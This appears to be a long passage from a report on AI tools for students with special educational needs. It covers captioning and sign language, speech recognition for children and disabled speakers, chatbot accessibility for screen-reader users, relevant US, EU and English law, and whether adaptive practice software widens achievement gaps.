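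Captions can be hard to follow even when every word is correct. In a class discussion, "I disagree" means little to a student who cannot tell who said it. Missing speaker labels were among the most common faults that Thompson and colleagues found in automatic captions. *AI-Driven Affective Captioning* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation, notes that captions also leave out tone and emphasis, which a teacher may use to signal that a remark is a joke or that a point will be in the exam.

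Captions are also rated lower when they are delayed. In a study by Thompson and colleagues, a two-second delay lowered the average rating of automatic captions from 5.2 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Broadcasters' captions lagged by more than eight seconds on average, which lowered their rating from 5.1 to 3.7. Students, unlike television viewers, also have to respond to what they read. If the teacher asks a question and a hearing classmate replies at once, a deaf student may still be reading the question.

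### What do deaf students learn from captions and interpreters?

Deaf college students usually do better with captions than without them. Alsalamah (2020), in *Using Captioning Services With Deaf and Hard of Hearing Students*, found better performance in five of seven experiments from 1989 to 2019. It is less clear whether captions work as well as a sign language interpreter.

The best-known comparison is *Benefits of Sign Language Interpreting and Text Alternatives* (Marschark, Leigh and colleagues, 2006), in which 95 deaf university students watched a 15-minute lecture. Some had an interpreter, some had live text from a trained operator who condensed the lecturer's words, and some had both. Students with text alone answered 67% of the test questions correctly, compared with 53% for those with an interpreter alone and 56% for those with both. Students in the last group said they found it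 hard to decide where to look.

The advantage of text disappeared when the researchers repeated the comparison with 60 students and lectures that included slides. Students with condensed text scored 72%, those with word-for-word text 65% and those with an interpreter 74%, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Two smaller experiments with secondary school students also found no clear advantage for any format, although one had only 15 participants and could have missed a large difference.

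Neither service gave deaf students the same access as hearing students had, who scored 84% on the first test. The hearing students knew more about the topics beforehand, but they still learned more after the researchers adjusted for this. In a related study, interpreters who took the same test without seeing the lecture scored 57%, about the same as the deaf students who watched it with an interpreter. Either the interpreted lecture taught those students very little, or general knowledge was enough to answer many of the questions.

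In *On the Coexistence of Captions and Sign Language as Accessibility Solutions*, Pavani and Leonetti (2026) rightly conclude that the evidence cannot settle whether students learn more when schools that can afford both captions and sign language provide them together. They found only four papers that tested this, and the results conflict. In one, 62 deaf signers in Korea watched an educational video with an interpreter, and those who also had captions understood more. In another, 54 deaf university students learned less from videos with both than from videos with either one alone.

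Skilled operators produced Marschark's text, so these results do not carry over to software that makes errors such as dropping a "not". Studies of automatic captions have mostly asked deaf students for their opinions. In *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (Samaradivakara, Pathirage and colleagues, 2025), 24 students from a deaf school tried captions displayed in smart glasses and rated their own comprehension. According to Marschark and colleagues, deaf students often overestimate how much of a signed lecture they have understood, so such ratings can mislead.

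A randomised trial has tested automatic captions, but not with deaf students. In *Correcting automatically generated closed captions for online learning materials* (2026), researchers assigned 144 psychology undergraduates to lecture recordings with uncorrected captions, corrected captions or none. The three groups did equally well on 12 quizzes, although students believed that captions helped them. The researchers suggest that correcting captions may not be the best use of money. Most participants were presumably learning from the sound, since those without captions did just as well, so that advice should not extend to deaf students.

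No published experiment appears to have compared what deaf school students learn from automatic captions, human captions and an interpreter in the same lessons. Schools are already choosing between these options, and they often choose automatic captions because they cost much less.

### Why captions do not replace sign language

A deaf child who grew up with British Sign Language (BSL) reads English captions in a second language. BSL has its own grammar and vocabulary, so being fluent in it does not make someone a fast reader of English. Word-for-word captions can run faster than many deaf students read. An interpreter can also voice a student's signed question to the class, which captions of the teacher's speech cannot do.

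Automatic sign translation could in principle help with both problems. One task is to turn video of a signer into text or speech, and the other is to turn speech into signing by an animated figure, or avatar. Both are harder than captioning. Signers use the face and body as part of the grammar. Raised eyebrows, for example, can turn a statement into a question, and software that tracks only the hands will miss the difference. Signers also assign people and things to places in the space around them, then point to those places to refer back to them.

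Developers have far less sign language data than speech data to train on. In 2023, Google researchers released what was then the largest public collection of American Sign Language video with English captions, which held about 1,000 hours. OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper, its speech recognition model, on 680,000 hours of speech.

An article in Times Higher Education recommends signing avatars for fixed content such as safety briefings, and human interpreters for complex debate. This advice comes from practitioners rather than an experiment, but it makes sense because a fluent signer can check a recorded briefing before students see it, which isn't possible with a live translation. Like captions, avatars should be judged by whether deaf students can answer questions about the content.

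### When the student is the speaker

Students also need software to recognise their own voices when they dictate an essay, read aloud to a tutor or talk in a captioned class. The rates below come from different software and recordings, so only the large differences are informative.

| Speakers | Word error rate | Speech tested |
|---|---|---|
| Typical adults, best system | about 2% | Read aloud |
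| Typical adults, best system | 5–12% | Spontaneous |
| Children aged 8–11 | 15% | Mostly longer passages read aloud |
| Children aged 5–7 | 34% | Single words and short utterances |
| Children aged 3–4 | 58% | Single words and short utterances |
| People who stammer, best system | 14% | Interviews, ignoring repetitions |
| People with moderate dysarthria | often over 30% | Various |
| People with severe dysarthria | often over 60% | Various |

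The figures for children come from *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition* (Li, 2026), which tested a recogniser before adapting it to children's speech. Children have higher voices than adults, pronounce words less consistently and are scarce in the training recordings. Part of the difference between age groups arises because some test recordings contain only a single word, which gives the software no context to help identify it.

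Dysarthria is slurred speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles, and it is common in children with cerebral palsy. The rates in the table are from *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), which summarises earlier studies. There is less research on children, but *Evaluating Speech to Text for Children with Speech Impairment* reports substantial errors from all three recognisers it covers. Autistic children's speech can also be hard to transcribe. In *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026), error rates were higher for autistic children with more marked autistic behaviour, both under and over eight.

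Average error rates are particularly unhelpful for deaf speakers. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), Amazon's Alexa made no errors with half of the participants, recognized nothing that two others said, and had error rates from 0.6% to 31% with the rest. A school cannot tell from such a study whether a particular deaf student can use dictation, but it can find out in ten minutes by letting the student try.

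A recording of someone who stammers can have two correct transcripts. If a student says "can I, I, I borrow a pen", a dictation program should write "can I borrow a pen", but a speech therapist needs to see the repetitions. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 models against both versions. Whisper's error rate was 16% for the words people intended and 25% for the sounds they made. The best model for exact transcripts ranked only fifth for intended words. Even the best model for intended words turned one speaker's "I had therapy" into "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." A student who stammers may therefore need different software for writing essays and for speech therapy.

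### Teaching the software new voices

The Speech Accessibility Project collects and transcribes recordings of people with speech disorders in the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico so that developers can train speech recognition models on them. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) describes a competition in which 12 of 22 teams achieved a lower word error rate than Whisper. A freely available model, dys-asr's *parakeet-ctc-0.6b-sapc2*, has an error rate of 11.5% on the project's recordings, down from 24.6% before it was trained on them. However, the project recruits adults, so a child with cerebral palsy may benefit less.

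Speech recognition can improve for everyone and still leave disabled speakers further behind in relative terms. Between 2008 and 2023, the lowest error rates fell to a third of their earlier level for dysarthric speech and to a fifth for other speech. For example, if the error rate for dysarthric speech was three times the rate for other speech in 2008, it would have been five times the rate in 2023.

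DrivenData, a company that runs data science competitions, assembled more than 500 hours of transcribed children's speech. The resulting open model, described in DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti*, gets 11% of words wrong at ages 5 to 7 and 31% at ages 3 and 4. Noise remains a serious problem. The winning entry in the competition, an earlier version of this work, got 19% of words wrong overall but about 48% in noisy classroom recordings.

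Developers can also tune a model to one person by continuing its training solely on phrases that person has recorded. According to *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026), Google's Project Euphonia found that this substantially reduces errors for dysarthric speech and has released free tools for doing it. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) presents a way to spread out the work. The system collects corrections made during a conversation, prompts the deaf speaker to record short phrases containing the corrected words, and retrains on those recordings.

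Tuning burdens a child in ways it does not burden an adult. Speaking can be tiring for someone with dysarthria, and a growing child's voice changes, so the recordings will probably need repeating. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* also stresses that a lower error rate does not by itself make a program useful. A program that gets one word in five wrong but always recognises "stop" and "help" may serve a student better than a more accurate one that misses them.

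### How a reading tutor marks a correct word wrong

Leo, an invented six-year-old, reads well for his age but pronounces "r" as "w". A reading-tutor program shows him "The rabbit ran to the road." He reads all six words correctly. The program's speech recogniser, which has had little training on speech like his, transcribes this as "The habit went to the road." The program compares the transcript with the sentence, marks two words wrong and reports an accuracy of 67%.

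It then asks him to read the sentence again, and the same thing happens. If the program estimates mastery in the way described earlier for adaptive practice software, one wrong answer lowers its estimate that Leo can read "rabbit" from 50% to 11%, and a second lowers it to less than 2%. The program gives him easier books and extra practice on words he already knows, when he needs help with a speech sound. His teacher sees a report of poor reading, although anyone sitting beside him would have heard "wabbit" and known that he had read the word.

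A developer can set the software to accept the word on the page more readily, but it will then pass more words that children have misread, such as "horse" for "house". A stricter method is to accept a reading as correct only when the software's transcript matches the page. Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Transcribing Children's Speech*, tried this with two sets of recordings of Dutch children. When the method accepted a recording as correct, it was right at least 98% of the time. But it accepted only 42% of the recordings in one set and 18% in the other, so a person would have to check the rest. For Leo, the safest program would leave an uncertain word unmarked and save the audio for his teacher.

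### Speech screening and therapy

Software that transcribes unclear speech poorly can still help to measure how unclear it is. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Intelligibility Assessment in Children With Dysarthria* (Choi, Moya-Galé and colleagues, 2026), five systems and 168 adult listeners transcribed the speech of 20 children. With four of the systems, the children whom the software transcribed worst were generally those the listeners found hardest to understand. A therapist might use a system's accuracy score to track a child's progress without recruiting listeners each time. But with only 20 children, the study cannot show how reliably the score would detect a small improvement in one child.

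Automatic transcripts may also save therapists time. Choi and colleagues cite a study of school-age children with developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with learning and using language. Software transcribed the children's stories more accurately than speech and language therapists who wrote them down as the children spoke.

Screening for speech disorders is more demanding because the software has to record the exact sounds a child makes. A model that corrects "wabbit" to "rabbit" is useless for this. DrivenData has released a second model that transcribes individual speech sounds, but it gets 32% of them wrong at ages 5 to 7 and 36% at ages 3 and 4, when screening is most valuable.

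The US National AI Institute for Exceptional Education, based at the University at Buffalo, is working on screening and therapy. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Education set it up in 2023 with $20 million to address a shortage of speech-language pathologists. Its planned AI Screener would analyse young children's speech and behaviour in class to find those who may need an assessment. Its AI Orchestrator would help specialists choose and deliver support for each child.

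Even an accurate screener would produce many false alarms. Suppose 80 of 1,000 children have a speech or language disorder, and the screener detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 72 children who need help and 92 who do not. Specialists would have to assess all 164, which could lengthen the waiting list that the screener was meant to shorten. A technical test can show how often the screener agrees with a specialist. To show that children benefit, researchers would have to compare schools that use the screener with schools that don't, and measure how soon children get help and how well they communicate a year later.

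### Word prediction in communication aids

Students who cannot rely on speech may use a communication aid, a device that speaks the words or symbols they select by touch, switch or eye movement. Selecting letters this way is slow, so many aids use a language model to predict the next word from what the student has already written. The student then picks from a ranked list of likely words.

Word prediction saves selections, but reading the list of suggestions takes time. Suppose a student needs two seconds to select a letter or word, plus one second per selection to check the suggestions when using prediction. Writing "photosynthesis" without prediction takes 14 selections, or 28 seconds. With prediction, if the word appears after three letters, it takes four selections, or 12 seconds. But "cat" takes six seconds without prediction and nine with it if the word appears after two letters. A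 student who reads slowly or has poor eyesight will gain less.

Developers can estimate how many selections prediction saves by running the software on existing text, without involving students. This estimate leaves out the time students spend reading the list and whether the message is their own. If a student selects "I want" and the aid offers "to go home", accepting the phrase takes one selection, while "to ask about the experiment" might take twenty. A trial with students should therefore check whether they said what they meant, as well as how fast they said it.

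## Can disabled students operate the tools, and what does the law require?

Students who rely on a screen reader or keyboard can operate the best-known AI chatbots, but they often have to hunt for controls and replies that their classmates see at a glance. US and European laws require many digital products to be accessible, and English schools must make reasonable adjustments for disabled pupils. None of these laws requires suppliers to prove that disabled students learn more with their products. Many disabled students already use AI for school. The Educating All Learners Alliance's *Prioritizing Students with Disabilities in AI Policy* (2026) cites a US survey in which the share was 73%, compared with 63% for other students.

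### The four principles of WCAG

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the international standard for making websites and apps usable by disabled people. They rest on four principles, which Amado-Salvatierra (2026), in *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials*, illustrates with failures like these:

| Principle | Meaning | Example of a failure |
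|---|---|---|
| Perceivable | Students can see, hear or feel the content | A chart has no description, so a blind student hears nothing |
| Operable | Students can work every control | A student who cannot use a mouse cannot open a quiz |
| Understandable | Text is readable and pages behave predictably | A menu changes place from one page to the next |
| Robust | Assistive technology can interpret the code | A captioning program cannot find the video player's controls |

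Each principle has testable criteria at three levels: A, AA and the strictest, AAA. Most institutions aim for AA, which requires, for example, a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background.

A tool can meet WCAG level AA and still produce text that a student cannot understand, because the reading-level criterion applies only at level AAA. This matters for students with SEN because most of them have difficulties with learning, language or attention rather than sight or movement.

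### A chat tutor by keyboard and screen reader

Amina, an invented student, is fifteen and blind. Her screen reader reads the text on a page aloud, as text-to-speech does, but also announces buttons and headings and lets her move between them with the keyboard. She wants a chat tutor to help her with quadratic equations.

A blind student using a screen reader presses the Tab key to move through the controls and hears the name of each. If the developer gave a button an icon but no label, she hears only "button" and has to press it to find out what it does. Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna (2025), in *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users*, found such buttons in ChatGPT and Perplexity. They and two other experts tested these two chatbots, as well as Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. Three of the five testers were blind.

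After sending a question, a sighted student would see a moving icon while the tutor works. Copilot gave the screen reader nothing to announce during this wait, so a blind user could not tell a slow reply from a broken connection. Gemini triggered an announcement that it had responded, but the user had to find the reply. ChatGPT's reply was read aloud automatically. To hear a line again, users of all four tools had to navigate back to it with a series of keyboard commands.

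The tutor's reply appears a few words at a time. Developers can mark part of a page as a "live region", so that a screen reader announces any change there. If the screen reader announces every few words, new text can interrupt the sentence Amina is listening to, but if it waits for the whole reply, she hears nothing while her classmates are already reading.

The reply contains the formula x = (3 ± √5) / 2. If the tutor displays it as a picture without a description, Amina hears nothing. If it displays raw typesetting code, she hears "backslash frac" and a string of brackets. If it uses MathML, a format that records the formula's structure, a suitable screen reader can announce where the fraction begins and ends and let her explore each part.

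The tutor then sets a timed quiz. Listening to four answer options takes longer than reading them, and a student who selects answers with a switch may need even more time. WCAG requires most time limits to be adjustable. If this one is not, the student cannot use the extra time their IEP allows.

Google's *Gemini Accessibility Conformance Report* (2025), which covers the education version, lists buttons whose visible labels differ from their names in the code, so a student using voice control cannot press them by saying the label. Parts of Gemini's quiz page disappear when a student with low vision enlarges it to 200%, and a keyboard user cannot scroll one section of it.

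Companies change these products often, so they may since have fixed some of these faults. The PageLive Project's more recent *Screen Reader Experience Analysis on claude.ai* (2026) found Anthropic's chatbot usable with a screen reader, though several actions took much more effort or guesswork than they would for a sighted user.

### Why automatic checks miss these faults

In the largest recent audit, *Multi-Tool Analysis of User Interface & Accessibility in Deployed Web-Based Chatbots*, Rajmohan, Desai and Das (2025) tested 106 chatbots from education, healthcare, customer service and other fields. More than 80% had at least one critical accessibility issue. Missing structure and wrongly described controls were especially common, but the paper reports their frequency inconsistently. The abstract gives 45% as the share of chatbots with these faults, while the results section gives almost the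 same figure as their share of all faults.

The same chatbots averaged 87 out of 100 for accessibility on Lighthouse, Google's free automatic checker. Leporini's four chatbots all scored above 90%. An automatic checker compares a page's code with a list of rules. It can detect that a button has no label, but it is much worse at judging whether a label is correct or whether a student could find her way back to a reply. It also usually tests the page before anyone has typed a question, so, as Silktide's *AI chatbots are inaccessible* points out, there is no reply to test. AbilityNet's *Expert guidance to make AI work for everyone* warns that page-by-page audits can also miss problems with replies that appear gradually.

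Using a second checker doesn't necessarily help. Rajmohan and colleagues found close agreement between the accessibility scores from Lighthouse and PageSpeed Insights, but the agreement is weak confirmation because PageSpeed Insights runs Lighthouse. Independent checkers can give contradictory results. The review *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) describes a comparison in which Google's Bard passed one checker, but another found 26 issues in the code that describes controls to screen readers. ChatGPT failed the first checker, but the second found no such issues.

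The review also includes a check of 20 generative AI applications used in education. Midjourney, an image generator, did best, with one error and six contrast faults. That result concerns Midjourney's web page and doesn't show whether a blind student could tell what was in the images.

A teacher can learn more by trying to finish one exercise using only the keyboard. A guide from the US teachers' union NEA (2025) suggests similar checks, such as whether students can change the text size and whether the screen is free of distractions. But students who use assistive technology should try the tool too, because a chatbot that an expert can manage may be too hard for a twelve-year-old. Leporini's blind testers each had more than 20 years' experience with screen readers, whereas many school students are still learning to use theirs, as Khan Academy's *ADA Title II and Digital Accessibility* notes.

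### Can schools trust suppliers' reports?

Many suppliers publish an accessibility conformance report, in which they rate their product on each WCAG criterion as "supports", "partially supports" or "does not support". Google rates Gemini as "partially supports" on 23 of the 55 criteria at levels A and AA. SchoolAI (2026), whose platform is designed for schools, reports full support for every criterion it considers applicable except one, which concerns enlarged text on pages for teachers and administrators.

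SchoolAI comes out ahead on a count of the ratings and may be the better choice, but a simple count could penalise Google for looking harder for faults. Google names the pages where each fault occurs, while SchoolAI leaves most of its explanations blank. SchoolAI also excludes material that users create or upload, treats text inside AI-generated images as outside its control, and states that its report does not guarantee accessibility.

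Suppliers usually test their own products or pay someone to do it. Tucker, Rall and Ireton (2026), in *Voluntary Product Accessibility Templates*, examined 15 accessibility reports on library databases and journals and found that most suppliers who named an auditor had used their own staff. They cite a 2020 study in which 10% of such reports fully matched the results of manual tests and 61% matched in part. AI tools may differ from library products, but there is no obvious reason to expect more accurate reports on software that changes every few weeks.

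The most useful reports list what has not been tested. Kuraplan (2026), which makes a lesson-planning tool, says that its report does not yet fully cover screen readers or the worksheets and slides that teachers export. A school could ask every supplier which screen readers it used, whether it tested complete conversations, and when.

### Worksheets and pictures made accessible by AI

An accessible lesson-planning tool can still produce an inaccessible worksheet. Amado-Salvatierra had one AI model make educational materials from an ordinary request and from one that spelled out WCAG criteria. The average score on an accessibility checklist was 24.2% with the ordinary request and 96.7% with the detailed one. The gain is less impressive than it looks because the detailed request described much of what the checklist measured. Each request also produced only one item of each type, and only one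 person scored them. Still, asking for proper headings and picture descriptions takes a teacher almost no effort.

For blind students, image descriptions matter most. An AI model can describe a picture within seconds, but Pieriboni, Buzzi and Leporini (2026) stress that students need to know what a formula or diagram means as well as what it looks like. Suppose a graph shows the temperature of water as it is heated, with a flat stretch at 100°C while the water boils. "A line rising from 20 to 100 degrees" describes the graph fairly well but leaves out the flat stretch, which is the point of the lesson.

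According to Amado-Salvatierra, Cardia and colleagues found that AI descriptions of science and mathematics images could closely resemble human ones in wording but more often left out an axis label, a data point or a step in a diagram. Overall ratings can hide such errors. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* reports a score of 8.3 out of 10 for an AI tool that described ten images from news articles, but a high score on news images is little evidence that the tool can describe a graph accurately.

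A more useful error rate would count the wrong and missing facts in each description. Suppose a model reads each value on a graph correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it reads all the values on a ten-value graph correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so about four descriptions in ten would contain at least one wrong value. A single wrong sign in a formula can also change the answer.

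A blind student often cannot check an AI model's description against the picture, as a sighted student can. If the model misreads 36 grams on a graph as 63, the description sounds just as fluent, and she may notice the error only if the number conflicts with something else she knows. Asking the model again may produce the same mistake, so she needs an independent source, such as the table of data behind the graph, a raised-line version she can feel, or a description her teacher has checked.

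### What each law demands

| Law | Who has to act | Main requirement | Proof that students learn more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US web accessibility rule | Public schools, including for software they license | WCAG 2.1, level AA | No |
| US special education law (IDEA) | Public schools | Suitable services and assistive technology for each eligible student | Partly, for services in an IEP |
| European Accessibility Act | Companies that sell certain products and services to consumers | Accessible products, websites and apps | No |
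| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of "high-risk" AI | Risk controls, human oversight and, for suppliers, accessibility | No |
| Equality Act 2010 (England) | Schools | Reasonable adjustments for disabled pupils | No |

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids public schools to discriminate against disabled students. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act places a similar duty on schools that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Justice added a technical standard for public bodies' websites and apps under the ADA. The rule also covers websites and apps they provide through contracts or licences, so it applies to an AI tutor that a district buys from a company.

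Public bodies serving a population of 50,000 or more were due to comply by 24 April 2026. Four days before that date, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed their deadline to 26 April 2027. Smaller bodies and special district governments now have until 26 April 2028.

School associations had told the Department that many districts lacked the money and staff to comply, and one feared that compliance would become a rushed box-ticking exercise. A member of Congress argued that AI could not yet reliably convert science and mathematics materials without human checks. Accessibility organisations replied that even complex learning technology can be accessible if developers plan for it from the start, and that a delay would shut students out. The Department sided with the schools and postponed the compliance dates,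 but it kept the same standard, and the general ban on discrimination still applies. According to Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA*, the Department has signalled a further review, so schools and suppliers should check for later changes.

IDEA comes closest to requiring evidence of learning, because it requires the special education services in an IEP to be based on peer-reviewed research "to the extent practicable". The school, not the supplier, must meet this requirement, and the wording gives it a lot of leeway where little research exists. Some federal school-improvement money also comes with evidence requirements, but a program can qualify on its average results without showing that it helps students with disabilities.

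**European Union.** The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 (Enabled.in, *AI Chatbot Accessibility*). It covers listed consumer products and services, including computers, e-books and online sales, but not every program a school uses. The Act is therefore more likely to cover a company that sells tutoring subscriptions to parents online than one that sells only to schools. A separate directive covers public bodies' websites, but member states may exempt most school content.

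The EU AI Act classes several uses of AI in education as high-risk, including deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned and detecting cheating in tests. Adaptive practice software can be high-risk if it uses its evaluation of students to steer their learning, but a program that only reads text aloud would not be. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works, allow for human oversight and meet accessibility requirements. They must also show suitable accuracy, though software can accurately estimate what a student knows without helping her learn.

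The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education, so suppliers need to check the amended text for the date that applies to them. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban could affect classroom use of products like the emotion-naming glasses described earlier.

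In England, the Equality Act 2010 requires schools to make reasonable adjustments, including providing aids such as suitable software, so that disabled pupils are not at a substantial disadvantage. Schools must plan ahead rather than wait for a pupil to struggle. Whether an adjustment is reasonable depends on its cost, its practicality and how much it would help. If a class uses a chat tutor that a blind pupil cannot operate, the school might have to find another tool or provide the same help in another way. The UK's web accessibility regulations for public bodies add little because they exempt most school content, though not essential online services such as admissions.

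The Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI products in January 2025 and has since revised them. The original version covered areas such as harmful content, security, privacy and testing. It was guidance rather than law, and its expectations of suppliers did not include trials showing that pupils learned more.

### Screen limits and students who need devices

Schools that restrict screens have good reasons. Devices distract the students who use them and those sitting nearby, and a student with ADHD may find it especially hard to ignore a game on the same device as the lesson. Students can also hand too much of their work to a chatbot. Some students with SEN may therefore benefit more than their classmates from lessons without screens.

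For other students, a limit on minutes makes no sense. A communication aid may be one student's only way to speak in class, and another student may need a screen reader to read in every subject. A simple time limit would count an hour spent listening to a history chapter the same as an hour of videos.

The usual compromise is an exception for disabled students, often tied to an IEP or similar plan. This protects students who have a plan, but not a student whose dyslexia nobody has identified. It also makes the device conspicuous, which embarrassed some of the Swedish students in Svensson's study. If a school goes back to paper for everyone else, students who use text-to-speech will have to rely on scanned worksheets.

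A school can avoid much of this conflict if it limits activities rather than minutes. It could ban games and open-ended chatbot use during lessons, exempt assistive technology from any time limit, and keep a digital copy of every paper worksheet for any student who wants to listen to it.

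## When does personalised learning widen the gap?

A tool that every student can operate may still leave students with SEN further behind, because their classmates may use it more or learn more from each hour. Suppose, for illustration, that over a year students without SEN practise on a mathematics program for 30 hours and gain 0.005 SD an hour, while students with SEN practise for 20 hours and gain 0.003 SD an hour. The first group gains 0.15 SD and the second gains 0.06 SD, so the gap widens by 0.09 SD.

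| | Gain without SEN (SD) | Gain with SEN (SD) | Growth of the gap (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours and hourly gains both unequal | 30 × 0.005 = 0.15 | 20 × 0.003 = 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Equal hours only | 0.15 | 30 × 0.003 = 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Equal hourly gains only | 0.15 | 20 × 0.005 = 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Both equal | 0.15 | 30 × 0.005 = 0.15 | 0 |

Both groups gain in the first row, but the gap still grows by 0.09 SD. Ensuring that both groups practise for 30 hours removes only a third of that growth. Equalising hourly gains as well stops the gap from growing but doesn't narrow it. To narrow it, students with SEN have to gain more than their classmates, which would take over 50 hours of practice at 0.003 SD an hour.

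### Who practises?

In 2022 Khan Academy reported a gain of 0.26 SD for students who used its mathematics exercises for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem*, published in Education Next, pointed out that only 4.7% of students did so. It also found that the published results of three rival programs were based on similarly small shares of students.

Low use widens the gap only if the few heavy users are mostly students who were already ahead. The evidence on whether they are is mixed. In Washington, DC, the heaviest users of Zearn, another mathematics program, were more likely to come from richer areas and less likely to be considered at risk. The Khan Academy study found no such pattern. Holt gives no figures for students with disabilities.

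Some programs discourage the students who most need them. Stacy Marple, a researcher Holt interviewed, watched a program give a seventh-grader the instruction "isolate the variable". The girl did not understand it and could not look up the word, so she clicked each answer in turn. Another program counted its explanatory videos as hints and took points off anyone who watched one, so few students did. A student with a language disorder would meet both obstacles more often than her classmates.

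Adding AI does not necessarily make students practise more. LA School Report describes a 2026 study in which students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions with an AI tutoring program. Students in one district used it for about two minutes a week, and those in another for about five.

### Do weaker students gain less from each hour?

*Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (Eames and colleagues, 2026) used three years of data on more than 200,000 US students to estimate the effect of Khan Academy in ordinary classrooms. A class that practised for 6.6 hours a year gained 0.031 SD more than it would have without practice, or about 0.0047 SD an hour. This is close to the invented rate for students without SEN.

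Keen students practise more and also tend to score higher, so comparing individual students would have exaggerated the benefit. Yamkovenko, one of the co-authors, explains in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* how the team avoided this. They compared the same teacher's classes in years with more and less practice, and used classmates' practice time in place of each student's own. Reading scores did not rise when classes practised more mathematics, which suggests that the teachers had not simply become better at everything. The design is careful, but nobody assigned practice time at random, and Yamkovenko works for Khan Academy.

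In a study of online maths practice, higher-achieving students benefited most, partly because they practised for longer and got through more skills. Co-author Emma Brunskill says in Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) that stronger and weaker students benefited more equally when the researchers counted skills mastered instead of hours. So weaker students may benefit less mainly because they master fewer skills per hour, not because they gain less from each skill. If the same is true of students with SEN, anything that helps them finish more exercises, such as text-to-speech for word problems, should help them gain more per hour.

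An earlier study of the same program found a similar pattern in districts where more than 20% of students were English learners. According to K-12 Dive, students there progressed on fewer skills in the same practice time, and the researchers thought the likely cause was the difficulty of working in a second language. A student with a language disorder may have the same difficulty working in their first language.

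Other studies suggest that weaker students gain just as much. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis of US research on adaptive tutoring programs, found an average effect of 0.27 SD in studies that targeted low achievers and 0.22 SD in studies of students in general. But these were different studies, often of different programs, so the comparison does not show who gains more when a whole class uses the same one. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) cites an older meta-analysis that found such programs worked less well for lower-performing students.

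*Just do it! Study time increases mathematical achievement scores* (Spitzer, 2021) analysed the work of more than 6,000 students in three countries. Low performers who practised more in the second year improved the most. Some of that improvement could be regression to the mean, because Spitzer selected students whose scores had been low in the first year.

Schools can increase practice if they make an adult responsible for it. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports a field experiment in India in which supervised sessions raised practice on Khan Academy from 7 to 47 minutes a week. Mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks, and students at all levels of achievement gained. The extra practice came to about 21 hours, so the gain per hour was more than four times what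 Eames and colleagues found. Extra practice alone probably does not explain the difference. The supervisors may have helped students to use the time better, or the students may have had more to gain.

### Help that students have to ask for

A chat tutor helps only students who write to it, and in the trial by Oreopoulos and Low the typical student seldom did, even in sessions that included a mistake. Angel Chung, who developed the AI tutor in the Taiwanese Python trial, told The Hechinger Report that students "usually don't know what they don't know". *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) cites research showing that students who were more engaged from the start, or had fewer barriers, were sometimes more likely to use voluntary tutoring. Students who find it hard to put a question into writing face an additional barrier to using a chat tutor.

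Gurung and colleagues tested a way around this with 635 students at a US middle school. In the autumn, all of them practised on IXL, an adaptive mathematics program. In the spring, university students joined them by video as tutors. The tutors initiated contact with students who had scored below the median on the previous year's state test, and helped the others only when asked.

Overall, students progressed faster in the spring than in the autumn. Those below the median improved 75% more on the MAP mathematics test than those above it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). The benefit was greatest for students furthest below the median. However, tutors who started conversations spent about seven and a half minutes with each student per session, while those who waited for requests spent one to three, so the extra time may have mattered more than who started the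 conversation.

With the smart glasses described earlier, which Holstein and colleagues tested in 2018, struggling students also did not have to ask for help, and the gap narrowed. According to Gurung and colleagues, the whole group learned more than classes taught as usual, so the weaker students did not gain at their classmates' expense.

### Free and paid tutors

Families who can pay may get a better AI tutor. In *FairTutor*, Xu (2026) sent 50 invented student questions to GPT-5, an expensive model, and Qwen3-8B, a small, cheap one. GPT-5's replies averaged 4.87 on a five-point scale, and Qwen3-8B's averaged 4.40. The difference was largest for scaffolding (4.64 against 3.64), which is help towards an answer in manageable steps and which students with SEN often need.

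The study involved no students, so it cannot show that anyone learned less from the cheap model. GPT-5 marked the replies, including its own, but a second model ranked the systems in the same order. Both tutors date from 2025, and free tutors have probably improved since. Xu also tried a system that used the cheap model for most questions and the expensive one only when the cheap reply was not good enough. It scored 4.76 at 28% of the cost, so suppliers could offer most of the quality to schools that cannot afford the best model for every question.

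### How typing errors lead to easier work

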